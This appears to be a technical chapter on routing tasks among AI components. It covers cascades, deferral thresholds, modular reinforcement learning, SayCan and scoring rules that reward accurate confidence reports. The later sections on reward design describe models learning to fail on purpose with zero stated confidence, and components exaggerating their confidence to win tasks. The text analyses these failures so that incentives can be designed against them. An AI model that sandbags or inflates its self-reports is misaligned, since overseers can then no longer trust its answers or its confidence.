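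Later tests with language models give learned deferral rules mixed support. Bouchard compared nine deferral scores on five benchmarks. A score trained to predict the next model's advantage from the text of the question and answer was best on three, and a simple average of token-level uncertainty was best on the other two.

### What cascades saved in 2026

A cascade pays for the first component on every task and for the second only on the tasks it defers. Compared with always using the second component, the saving is:

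saving = share of tasks kept − (first component's cost / second component's cost)

If the first component costs a third as much as the second, the cascade saves money only when the first component keeps more than a third of the tasks.

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested cascades at Khan Academy, an education non-profit. The models made 2,100 judgments about whether a student had shown understanding of a mathematical idea, and the small models also gave a probability that their judgment was correct. The study measured agreement with expert raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

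| Small and large model | AUROC | Deferred | Agreement, small alone | Agreement, cascade | Agreement, large alone | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.86 | 7% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 47% | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 13% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 81% |

The Gemini cascade was the only one that did worse than its large model by a statistically clear margin. Flash Lite gave only three different confidence values, all close to 100%, so no threshold could pick out enough of its mistakes. The Claude result is largely due to Haiku, which nearly matched Opus on its own. The cascade closed about half of the small gap between them.

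In *UCCI*, Kotte (2026) reports a 31% cost saving on 75,000 searches in a photo-management system, where models with 4 and 12 billion parameters picked out details such as the camera and lens. That figure includes only the cost of the model whose answer the system used for each search. The small model cost 33% as much as the large one and kept about 46.5% of searches, so including its runs on the searches it passed on reduces the saving to about 13%.

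For coding agents, a failed first attempt can be long and expensive. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) describes a cascade that switches to a larger model when the smaller one runs out of time, so the decision depends on the smaller model's behaviour instead of its self-report. The cascade saves money on SWE-bench Verified, where 91% of tasks fall into the easier categories. If most tasks were hard, it would cost about as much as using the large model alone, plus the cost of the smaller model's wasted attempts.

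Using more than two models in a cascade rarely helps. In Bouchard's tests, the best two-model cascade beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Allowing three to five models brought no further gain in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never more than 0.43 points in the others.

A fixed sequence of models can force tasks through models that are unlikely to solve them. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) proposes a controller that can start with any model and skip others. After each answer, it estimates the quality and cost of every possible continuation, so it can reach a strong model even if the next one in the sequence is weak. This improved results by up to 14% on SWE-bench, but the approach is worthwhile only when the quality estimates are good.

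### Setting the threshold on held-out data

An owner can set the threshold with labelled tasks split into three parts:

1. Run every component on all the tasks, including those the cascade would not send it.
2. Use one part to fit the corrections to the reports.
3. On another part, compute the cascade's accuracy and cost at each possible threshold, and choose the cheapest one that meets the accuracy target.
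4. Measure the chosen cascade on the remaining part.

The calculation has to use the components' actual answers, because deferred tasks are often harder for the larger model too. In Kotte's system, the larger model scored almost the same on deferred searches (0.928) as on all searches (0.932), but in Burleigh's, agreement between Opus and the raters was 0.82 overall and 0.47 on the judgments that Haiku passed on. Using Opus's overall figure for those judgments would greatly overestimate the cascade's performance.

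*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives a way to check whether a cascade is more accurate than its fallback. The two give the same answers on deferred tasks, so their accuracy can differ only on the tasks the cascade keeps. If a cascade keeps 60% of tasks and the cheap component gets 92% of those right while the fallback would get 90%, the cascade is more accurate overall by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 percentage points. If the cheap component is less accurate than the fallback on the kept tasks, the cascade can save money but not improve accuracy.

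A search for the best deferral threshold should treat each type of task separately and include the option of deferring nothing. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), deferring 20 to 30% of items worked best for three types of error, but for another type any deferral reduced accuracy.

Choosing and testing a threshold on the same data can make it look better than it is. The effect was negligible for Burleigh, who had one threshold and 2,100 judgments. Bouchard's cascades of three or more models have more thresholds to fit. They often looked better than pairs on the data used to choose them but did worse on new data.

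An owner who needs a limit on errors must also allow for chance. Suppose a threshold keeps 200 test tasks and 6 of the answers are wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, but the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 6%, so the test doesn't establish a limit of 5%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a procedure that tests thresholds against upper bounds like this one and corrects for the number tested. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the limit still holds when confidence is a poor guide to correctness, but the procedure then tends to choose cautious thresholds that give up much of the saving.

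*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the permitted errors among the components. If a component keeps 10 of 100 tasks and gets 2 wrong, its own error rate is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the system's error rate. Each component gets a budget in these points, and if any component exceeds its budget on fresh data, the owner uses a fallback chosen in advance. The method passed its checks on three benchmarks, but with a total budget of 45 wrong answers per 100 tasks, which is far too many for most uses.

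The controller should apply the confidence threshold itself instead of telling the component to answer only when it is confident enough. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested such an instruction on open models. One model declined 10% of questions at a 50% threshold but only 6% at a 90% threshold, although the higher threshold should have made it decline more.

### Sending a task to a person or to nobody

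So far a wrong answer has been worth nothing. If it does harm, the controller may do better to ask a person or return no answer. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs 3 and no answer is worth 0. A person is right 95% of the time and costs 0.60. For tasks A and B, the options are worth:

| Option | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.50 − 3 × 0.50 = −1.00 | 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0 |
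| Defer to the second component | 0.55 − 3 × 0.45 − 0.15 = −0.95 | 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.65 |
| Ask a person | 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 − 0.60 = 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Give no answer | 0 | 0 |

The controller should send A to the person and B to the second component. If asking the person cost 0.90, the net value of asking about A would be −0.10, and the controller should return no answer for A.

Educational testing has long passed low-confidence cases to human raters. Burleigh describes essay-scoring systems that do this, and studies of short answers in which it removed all serious scoring errors on about half the test data. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference*, the released version of the model got 7.3% of 1,218 questions wrong. If a reviewer checked only the 243 answers (20%) with the lowest confidence, about a quarter of those would be wrong, and the error rate among the unchecked answers would be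 2.6%.

People may also be less accurate on the tasks the controller passes to them than on tasks in general. In Burleigh's data, Haiku's confidence averaged 91% when all three expert raters agreed and 83% when they didn't. The controller should therefore estimate a reviewer's accuracy from tasks that a component was unsure about.

If no model is likely to answer correctly, stopping early saves computation. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) compared cascades in which any model could decline a task with cascades in which only the last one could. Early abstention lowered a combined measure of errors, computing costs and unanswered questions by an average of 1.2% on GSM8K, 1.9% on a set of medical exam questions and 3.2% on MMLU, but raised it slightly for some pairs of small models.

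## Choosing between components by their value estimates

A stated chance of success suits tasks that end in success or failure. A robot or a game-playing program may instead have to pursue several goals at once for as long as it runs. Its designers can use reinforcement learning to train a separate module for each goal. At every step, the controller treats the modules' value estimates as self-reports and uses them to choose an action.

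A module's value estimate for an action is its prediction of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now, with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. A steady reward of 0.1 per step is therefore worth 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1.

*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses the example of a simulated rabbit on a grid of 25 squares. The FindFood module gets a reward of 1 when the rabbit eats and −0.1 on every other step. The AvoidWolf module gets −1 when the rabbit meets the wolf and 0.1 on every other step. A single learner would have to handle 25³ = 15,625 arrangements of rabbit, food and wolf, while each module handles only 25² = 625.

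### The scale problem

Multiplying all of AvoidWolf's rewards by ten multiplies its value estimates by ten. The order of its preferences stays the same, so a rabbit with only this module would behave exactly as before. In a contest with FindFood, however, the change can decide the outcome. These invented estimates show how:

| Action | FindFood | AvoidWolf | AvoidWolf, rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
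| North | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| East | 8 | 7 | 70 |
| South | 0 | 9 | 90 |

If the controller follows the module with the highest estimate, the rabbit goes north for food. After the multiplication, it goes south because 90 is greater than 10.

With Simpkins and Isbell's rewards, a safe rabbit would never look for food under this rule. AvoidWolf's reward for a safe step, multiplied by ten, is 1, so its estimate for a rabbit in no danger is 10. FindFood could match that only if the rabbit ate at every step. AvoidWolf's estimate also falls when the wolf comes close, so the rule becomes less likely to choose AvoidWolf when the rabbit most needs to follow it.

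Recalibration doesn't solve the scale problem. An owner can compare each module's estimates with the rewards it later receives, but even if both modules' estimates are perfectly accurate, the comparison doesn't show how many units of AvoidWolf's reward are worth one unit of FindFood's.

### W-learning

In *W-learning*, Humphrys (1995) proposed that each module bid the amount it would lose if the controller obeyed another module. A value estimate is a poor bid because it can be high even when every action is equally good for the module. The gap between the module's best and worst actions is a better bid, but it doesn't account for what the other modules are likely to do. A module doesn't need to compete if another module is suggesting the same action.

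In W-learning, each module suggests an action with a weight W, and the modules learn their weights from experience:

1. The controller takes the action with the highest W.
2. Each module that lost the contest subtracts what it got (its reward plus the discounted value of the new situation) from the value it had predicted for its own action.
3. It moves its W part of the way towards this difference.

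The winner's weight stays fixed because the winner gets roughly what it predicted. Updating the weight would pull it towards zero, and the contest would never settle.

In the table, FindFood loses 10 if the rabbit goes south and AvoidWolf loses 9 if it goes north, so FindFood wins. Humphrys sketches a proof that every such contest settles on a winner, but the winner can depend on which module starts in control. In one of his examples, module 1 loses 3 when the controller obeys module 2, module 2 loses 9 when it obeys module 3, and no module loses anything otherwise. If module 2 starts in control, module 1 takes over with a weight of 3 and keeps control. If module 3 starts in control, module 2 takes over with a weight of 9, and module 1's loss of 3 is too small to displace it. The second outcome is worse because module 1 loses 3, whereas no module loses anything when the controller obeys module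 1.

Adding a constant to all of a module's rewards doesn't affect its W, because the constant cancels in the subtraction, but multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies W by ten. Humphrys intended W to scale with the rewards. A designer can make a strong predator-avoider by setting the penalty for a visible predator at 10, or a weak one by setting it at 0.1. This works if one designer sets all the rewards, or if a search procedure tunes them together, as in Humphrys's experiments, but it doesn't help an owner who combines modules from different authors.

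### Q-decomposition

W-learning always takes an action that one of the modules suggested. In the table, going east is nearly the best action for both modules, but neither suggests it. Q-decomposition, which Russell and Zimdars proposed in 2003, can find such compromises. Each module reports a value for every action, and the controller takes the action with the highest total. The totals are 10 for north, 15 for east and 9 for south, so the rabbit goes east.

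The scale problem remains. Multiplying AvoidWolf's rewards by ten changes the totals to 10, 78 and 90, so the rabbit goes south. When Simpkins and Isbell made this change in their simulation, a controller that added up the values settled at a clearly lower score than before.

Adding the values also requires each module to learn under the controller's actual choices. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the future reward a module would get if it made every later decision itself. This estimate is usually too high when modules share an agent.

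*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows how the error can keep an agent from ever collecting a reward. Suppose an agent can stay put or collect one of two rewards of 10, and collecting one rules out the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, each module's estimate for staying put is 9, based on the assumption that the agent will collect that module's reward on the next step. The estimates add up to 18 for staying put and 10 for collecting either reward. The agent therefore stays put, and because the totals are the same at the next step, it does so forever. This happens whenever the discount factor is greater than each reward's share of their sum, which is 0.5 here.

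In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues found a similar failure in a small grid world with treasure worth 15 and gold worth 10. One square below the treasure, the agent kept walking into a wall until time ran out instead of taking the treasure, which would have ended the game. The treasure module valued the wasted move about as highly as taking the treasure, because its estimate was based on the agent taking the treasure later. The gold module then added the value of gold that the agent could also collect later. This error is separate from the overestimation caused by taking the maximum of noisy estimates, and it can persist even with unlimited training.

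The remedy is to change what each module learns from:

target for a module = its reward + discount × its own value for the action the controller chooses next

In the two-reward example, neither module receives a reward while the agent stays put, so their values for staying fall. Once the sum of these values drops below 10, the controller collects a reward.

Russell and Zimdars used Sarsa, a learning method that updates each module using the action the agent takes next. Some of those actions are chosen at random during training, and this affects the estimates. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead used the action with the highest total estimate. They proved that both the totals and the individual modules' estimates converge to the correct values when the program stores a separate value for each action in each situation. Versions of both methods learned the best route in the grid world, while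 modules trained independently did not.

### An impossibility argument

In 2006 Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued that there is no ideal way to combine modules whose reward scales are independent. They treated the modules as voters and the actions as candidates. In Simpkins and Isbell's account of the argument, an ideal controller would meet five conditions:

- Universality: it can handle any set of modules.
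- Unanimity: if every module prefers the same action, the controller takes it.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the choice between actions A and B does not depend on whether some other action C is available.
- Scale invariance: rescaling one module's values does not change the choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no module always gets its way.

With three or more actions, no controller can meet all five.

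Scale invariance is the most important condition. Suppose a module values action A at 5 and action B at 3. With a different unit and zero point, the same module could value A at 100 and B at 0. If the controller has to treat these reports alike, it can learn only one thing about A and B, which is that the module ranks A higher. Choosing an action is then like holding an election with ranked ballots.

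Arrow's theorem, a result from voting theory, applies when a controller combines modules' rankings of possible actions. As *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) states it, with three or more alternatives, a rule that respects unanimity, ignores irrelevant alternatives and produces a consistent ranking must make one voter a dictator. Majority voting, for example, can fail to produce a consistent ranking. If three modules rank the actions A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

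An owner can avoid the result by dropping one of the conditions, most directly by expressing all the rewards in a common unit, such as dollars or points in a game. Rescaling one module's values would then misstate what its goal is worth, so the controller has no reason to ignore the change, and adding the modules' values makes sense.

The owner still has to decide how much food is worth a given risk from the wolf. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to reinforcement learning. Under this result, the overall objective has to be a weighted sum of the separate ones, and the owner makes the tradeoff by choosing the weights. Some objectives don't fit this form, such as giving one goal absolute priority over another.

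A common zero point can be enough if no module's values fall below it, because the controller can then multiply the modules' values for each action instead of adding them. In the table, the products are 0, 56 and 0, so the rabbit goes east. Multiplying AvoidWolf's rewards by ten changes the products to 0, 560 and 0, but the rabbit still goes east.

Bhat and colleagues' solution was a "benevolent dictator", a controller with its own reward for the agent's overall goal. Simpkins and Isbell built one for the rabbit. It receives a reward of 1 when the rabbit eats, 0.5 for a safe step without food and 0 when the rabbit meets the wolf, and it learns by trial and error which module to follow in each situation. Multiplying AvoidWolf's rewards by ten did not lower the controller's score. This is expected, because the controller is an external router that learns from results and never reads the modules'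 values.

The experiment is weaker evidence that this controller makes better choices. The controller's reward was the same score that Simpkins and Isbell used to compare the methods, yet it only roughly equalled Q-decomposition when the modules' scales matched. The controller also loses some of the reduction in learning that modules provide. If it tracks the rabbit, food and wolf together, it must learn 15,625 × 2 = 31,250 values, half as many as a single learner with four actions.

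*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) introduces algorithms for balancing rewards that have no common scale and tests them on multi-step moral dilemmas. In Shabadi and Mallik's *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026), modules bid for control according to urgency, but all the objectives must be of the same kind, such as reaching a location.

### SayCan

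The chance of success can serve as the common unit. If a module's only reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discount, and it succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) uses this unit in SayCan, a system that controls a one-armed kitchen robot. Its components are skills such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge".

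A person gives the robot an instruction, such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" A language model gives each skill's description a probability of being the right next step, and the controller multiplies this probability by the skill's chance of success. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. With no sponge in view, the chances of success might be 0.05 and 0.9. The products are 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. The controller adds the chosen skill to the language model's prompt and repeats the process until it selects "done".

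Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, using PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model. Human raters judged whether the chosen steps were right and whether the robot carried them out.

| Version | Right plan | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, practice kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| Language model's scores alone, practice kitchen | 67% | Not reported |

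In the practice kitchen, including the chances of success cut the share of wrong plans from 33% to 16%. The gain was largest on 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings, where the share of correct plans rose from 18% to 64%. Including the chances of success made no difference on 15 instructions that stated the task plainly.

These results give only limited support for using learned values. Picking up objects was the only skill in the tests that used one. The system used a formula based on distance for moving around and a fixed 100% chance of success for putting an object down. Even the value for picking up came from a different learned policy (a program that chooses the robot's movements) than the one that moved the arm, although both had trained on the same skill.

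The learned values were not usable as probabilities without correction. They were generally about 0.2 when a pick-up was impossible and 0.5 when it succeeded, so the researchers stretched that range by hand:

chance of success = (value − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), limited to between 0 and 1

A value of 0.35 therefore counts as 50%. The correction puts the values in the right range, but pick-ups rated at 50% may not succeed half the time. An owner with a record of attempts could fit a Platt curve to it instead.

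Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the estimated chances of success. They also noted that SayCan could not easily recover when a skill failed despite a high value. Inner Monologue, a 2022 follow-up, addressed this by giving the language model feedback after each step from success detectors, scene descriptions or people. The public version of SayCan, which moves blocks and bowls on a simulated table, uses an object detector because the researchers had no learned values for the robot's skill.

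## Rewarding components for accurate reports

Recalibration corrects a report after the component has made it. An owner who trains the components, or pays outside operators for their work, can also reward accurate reports more than inaccurate ones. This is fairly simple for a single component that always gets the task. When several components compete for it, the reward must also account for how the controller chooses among them.

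### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a payment for a forecast that is highest on average when the forecaster states its true belief. A common example subtracts the squared error, as used in the Brier score, from 1:

payment = 1 − (q − outcome)²

Here q is the reported probability and the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is p, the average payment is:

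1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The report affects only the last term, so the best report is q = p. A component with a 60% chance of success averages 0.76 if it reports 60%, 0.72 if it reports 80% and 0.60 if it reports 100%.

Other penalties that look reasonable can reward exaggeration. One example is the absolute difference between the reported probability of success and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Under this penalty, a component that succeeds 60% of the time loses 0.48 on average if it reports 60%, but 0.40 if it reports 100%.

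The Brier payment has a different weakness: it rewards predictable outcomes, whether good or bad. A component with a 90% chance of success averages 0.91 at best, but one that fails on purpose and reports a 0% chance gets 1 every time.

### Adding a scoring rule to the reward for correct answers

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward encourages guessing and ignores confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier penalty to it in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about the question, answers it, considers what might be wrong and states its confidence. Its reward is:

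reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. With an honest report, the first term averages p and the penalty averages p(1 − p), so the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². That is 0.36 for a model with a 60% chance of being right and 0.81 for one with a 90% chance. A deliberate failure reported at 0% earns nothing, so the model gains by becoming more competent as well as by reporting honestly.

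Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some relevant paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training and with a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The last three columns are averages over six other datasets.

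| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR improved discrimination as well as calibration, whereas recalibrating with a single curve can improve only calibration. RLCR's confidence was still off by an average of 21 points on unfamiliar datasets. Its advantage over a classifier also depended on the subject. After training on mathematics, both had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics questions, but the classifier had a higher AUROC (0.78 versus 0.67).

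Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its analysis of what might be wrong, ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and the average response shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Adding the analysis to the ordinarily trained model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

They also used the reports to choose among several answers to the same question. Weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence worked better than both a simple majority vote and picking the most confident answer.

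### Rewards that teach a model to fail

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Brier penalty can have at most the same weight as the reward for correctness. With twice the weight, the expected reward for an honest report is p − 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model does better to give a wrong answer with 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty, another proper scoring rule, creates the same incentive below about 65%.

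They trained Qwen2.5-3B with each reward and measured its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing:

| Reward | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell proportionally more on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The double penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to about zero on another.

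Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, while keeping the honest report optimal. The trained models generally erred in the direction that the reward punished less. An owner should use the same reward for every component, since otherwise some components may report higher confidence than others for reasons unrelated to their abilities.

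Other researchers have changed what the reward measures. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses confidence stated during the reasoning as well as in the final answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) rewards the ranking of a model's confidence scores. A ranking reward can improve discrimination without giving the scores a common scale, so a controller would still have to recalibrate them before comparing components. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that even RLCR encourages calibration but does not guarantee it.

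### How selection breaks the incentive

Suppose one component has a true 60% chance of success and another reports 70%. The controller assigns the task to the component with the higher report and gives it a reward of 1 minus its squared error. The other component gets nothing.

If the first component accurately reports 60%, it loses the task and receives no reward. If it reports 71%, it gets the task and receives an average reward of 1 − 0.24 − 0.0121, or about 0.75. Exaggerating by 11 points lowers that average by only 0.0121, while losing the task removes the whole reward. If the rival's report of 70% was accurate, assigning the task to the first component lowers the system's chance of success by ten points.

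The RLCR reward has the same problem. A component that has probability p of success and reports q earns p² − (q − p)² on average, which is positive for any q between 0 and 2p. A component with a 40% chance of success therefore earns more by reporting 79% and getting the task than by reporting 40% and not getting it.

A forecaster can also profit by understating a rival option's chances. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5. An expert believes that solar's chance is only 1/3 and that the forecast for wind is right. The company pays experts for improving the forecast of whichever option it chooses. If the expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, having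 not improved the forecast for wind. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting that forecast. A controller that lets components assess one another creates the same opportunity.

Chen and colleagues credit Othman and Sandholm (2010) with first showing that no scoring rule can make honesty strictly best if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. The decision maker never observes the results of the other options, so the rule can't penalize inaccurate forecasts about them.

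### Choosing at random and rescaling the score

The remedy is to give every component some chance of getting the task, and to divide the chosen component's score by its chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be graded and the less likely ones count for proportionally more.

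In the example, the controller might give the task to the component with the higher report 95% of the time and to the other 5% of the time. If the first component reports 60%, it gets the task 5% of the time, and its average reward is 0.05 × (0.76 / 0.05) = 0.76. If it reports 71%, its average reward is 0.95 × (0.748 / 0.95), or about 0.75. The chance of getting the task cancels out, so the average reward is slightly higher for the honest report of 60%.

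The drawback is that 5% of tasks go to a component the controller rates lower. If the true chances of success are 70% and 60%, this lowers the overall success rate by half a percentage point. However, the controller also gets results from a component it would otherwise never test, and it can use them for recalibration.

Dividing by a small probability also makes rewards vary widely. The component that reports 60% receives nothing on 95% of tasks. On the rest, it receives 0.84 / 0.05 = 16.8 for a success and 0.64 / 0.05 = 12.8 for a failure. Its average reward is still 0.76, but the standard deviation is 3.3. Accurately reporting 60% instead of 71% raises the average by only 0.012 per task, so a component learning by trial and error would need about 76,000 tasks before the standard error of its average reward fell to that size.

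Subtracting a fixed amount from every score before dividing reduces the variance without changing the best report. If the controller subtracts 0.74, the two payments become 2 and −2, the standard deviation falls to 0.45, and the number of tasks falls to about 1,400. The component must then be able to pay when its adjusted score is negative.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids the random choice by asking for forecasts of related quantities that the decision maker can observe whichever option it takes. These proxies must predict success on the actual task.

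### Components that gain from being chosen

Chen and colleagues assume that forecasters don't care which option the decision maker chooses. An operator who earns a fee for each task does care. The table adds a fee of 0.10 to the example:

| Payment rule | Average earnings at 60% | Average earnings at 71% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest report always wins; only the winner gets a score | 0 | 0.75 |
| Highest report wins 95% of the time; score divided by the chance of selection | 0.76 | 0.75 |
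| Same, plus a fee of 0.10 for each task received | 0.77 | 0.84 |

The fee is small, but reporting 71% raises the chance of earning it from 5% to 95%. The expected gain is 0.09, more than seven times the penalty for exaggerating.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies forecasters with a stake in the decision, such as a weather forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall that the mayor will rent if rain is likely. Boutilier adds a payment that cancels this stake. In the earlier example, the controller would deduct 0.10 from the winner's score. Setting this deduction requires knowing what the task is worth to the operator, who may also value the data, the publicity or the chance of further work.

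Boutilier shows that a decision maker that knows this value only roughly can still limit how far the forecaster will misreport. His model concerns events, such as rain, that the decision doesn't affect, but similar arithmetic applies here. If the controller multiplies all the scores by 100, exaggerating by d costs the component 100 × d² on average. The component gains at most 0.09 in fees, so it loses more than it gains if it exaggerates by more than three percentage points. Multiplying the scores also makes the controller's payments 100 times as large.

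### Paying with a share of the result

A controller can also ask one adviser which component should get the task and how likely that component is to succeed, then follow the recommendation. The plain Brier reward would be dangerous here, because an adviser gets a higher reward for recommending a component that is certain to fail than for recommending one with an even chance of success.

*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) proves that the payment rules that work in this setting amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. A share pays in proportion to how well the project turns out, so an adviser that holds one earns the most by recommending the best option. If each additional share costs more than the last, the adviser buys until the price equals what it expects a share to pay, and the number it buys reveals that expectation.

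The RLCR reward has this form. Because "correct" is always 1 or 0, the reward simplifies to:

reward = 2q × correct − q²

A report of q buys 2q shares for a total price of q², and each share pays 1 if the answer is correct. An adviser who is 60% confident and reports 60% pays 0.36 for 1.2 shares and expects them to return 0.72, for an expected profit of 0.36. RLCR works as a payment when the controller always follows the adviser's recommendation, but it fails when components compete and the losers get nothing.

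Shares can also help when components compete for a task. If each component holds one share in the outcome regardless of which one does the task, the first earns 0.6 on average when it does the task itself and 0.7 when its better rival does. It therefore has no reason to exaggerate, and the controller doesn't have to choose at random.

However, the controller then rewards components that contributed nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, in general, it cannot reward components in proportion to how much their reports influenced it. It also cannot let any component bet against the project, since that component would profit from bad advice. Shares also elicit only the expected value of the recommended option, whereas the random method can elicit a full forecast for every option.

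### Second-price auctions and payment for success

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $30 to a bidder. If the best rival bid is $20, every bid above $20 wins at the same price, so the bidder gains nothing by bidding less than $30. If the best rival bid is $35, only a bid above $35 would win, and the bidder would pay $35 for something worth $30. Bidding the true value is best in both cases.

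A controller that assigns tasks must also account for whether a component will succeed, because the task's value to the controller depends on it. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) extends auction theory to tasks that agents may fail to complete. An earlier version, *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (2002), covers agents who privately know both their costs and their chances of failure. It presents mechanisms that are truthful and efficient for some versions of the problem and proves that no such mechanisms exist for others.

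The first section's example of a strong and a weak agent shows why payment has to depend on success. If a solved task is worth $10, the strong agent (cost $3, success rate 80%) yields an expected surplus of $5, and the weak one (cost $1, success rate 50%) yields $4.

Suppose the controller picks the agent with the largest reported surplus and pays it the reported value of its work minus the other agent's surplus. If the weak agent claims a 90% chance of success, it wins and receives $9 − $5 = $4 whether or not it succeeds, for a profit of $3.

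The controller can prevent this by paying $10 for a success and nothing for a failure, then subtracting the other agent's surplus in either case. If the weak agent exaggerates and wins, it averages 0.5 × $10 − $5 − $1 = −$1, so it does better to report honestly and lose. The strong agent averages 0.8 × $10 − $4 − $3 = $1. The controller keeps an average of $4, the surplus it would have had from the weak agent.

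The same rule fixes the problem in the earlier example without a random choice. The winner's reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus its rival's report of 0.7, so the component with a 60% chance of success would lose 0.1 per task on average by winning.

This rule has three practical weaknesses:

- The strong agent owes $4 when it fails. If the operator can refuse to pay, the weak agent can exaggerate, collect $5 when it succeeds and owe nothing when it fails, for an average profit of $1.50. The controller may therefore need a deposit.
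- The controller must be able to tell success from failure, which may require an audit.
- The incentive is weak once a component is clearly ahead. A component with an 80% chance and a rival at 70% earns the same whether it reports 75% or 99%. A controller that also uses the report to decide whether to review the work can't rely on its level.

### Auctions between learned modules

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang et al., 2020) uses second-price auctions to train modules that act one after another. At each step, the modules bid for the right to act. The winner pays the second-highest bid, takes its action, and receives any reward from the environment plus the price the next winner pays.

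These payments reward modules whose actions let other modules earn rewards later. Suppose one module fetches a key and another opens a door, and only opening the door earns a reward. Once the agent has the key, the door module can pay the key module for the right to act. If it pays 0.8 and the discount factor is 0.9, fetching the key is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the key module should bid 0.72.

The key module can receive too little if no other module bids nearly as much as the door module. If the second-highest bid is 0.1, for example, the key module receives only 0.1 for work that made the reward possible. Chang and colleagues solve this by giving every module a copy that bids against it. Both copies assign the action about the same value, so the second-highest bid is close to that value.

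Because all the money comes from one environment's reward, the bids share a common unit, unlike the value estimates of modules with unrelated reward scales.

### Repeated selection among selfish experts

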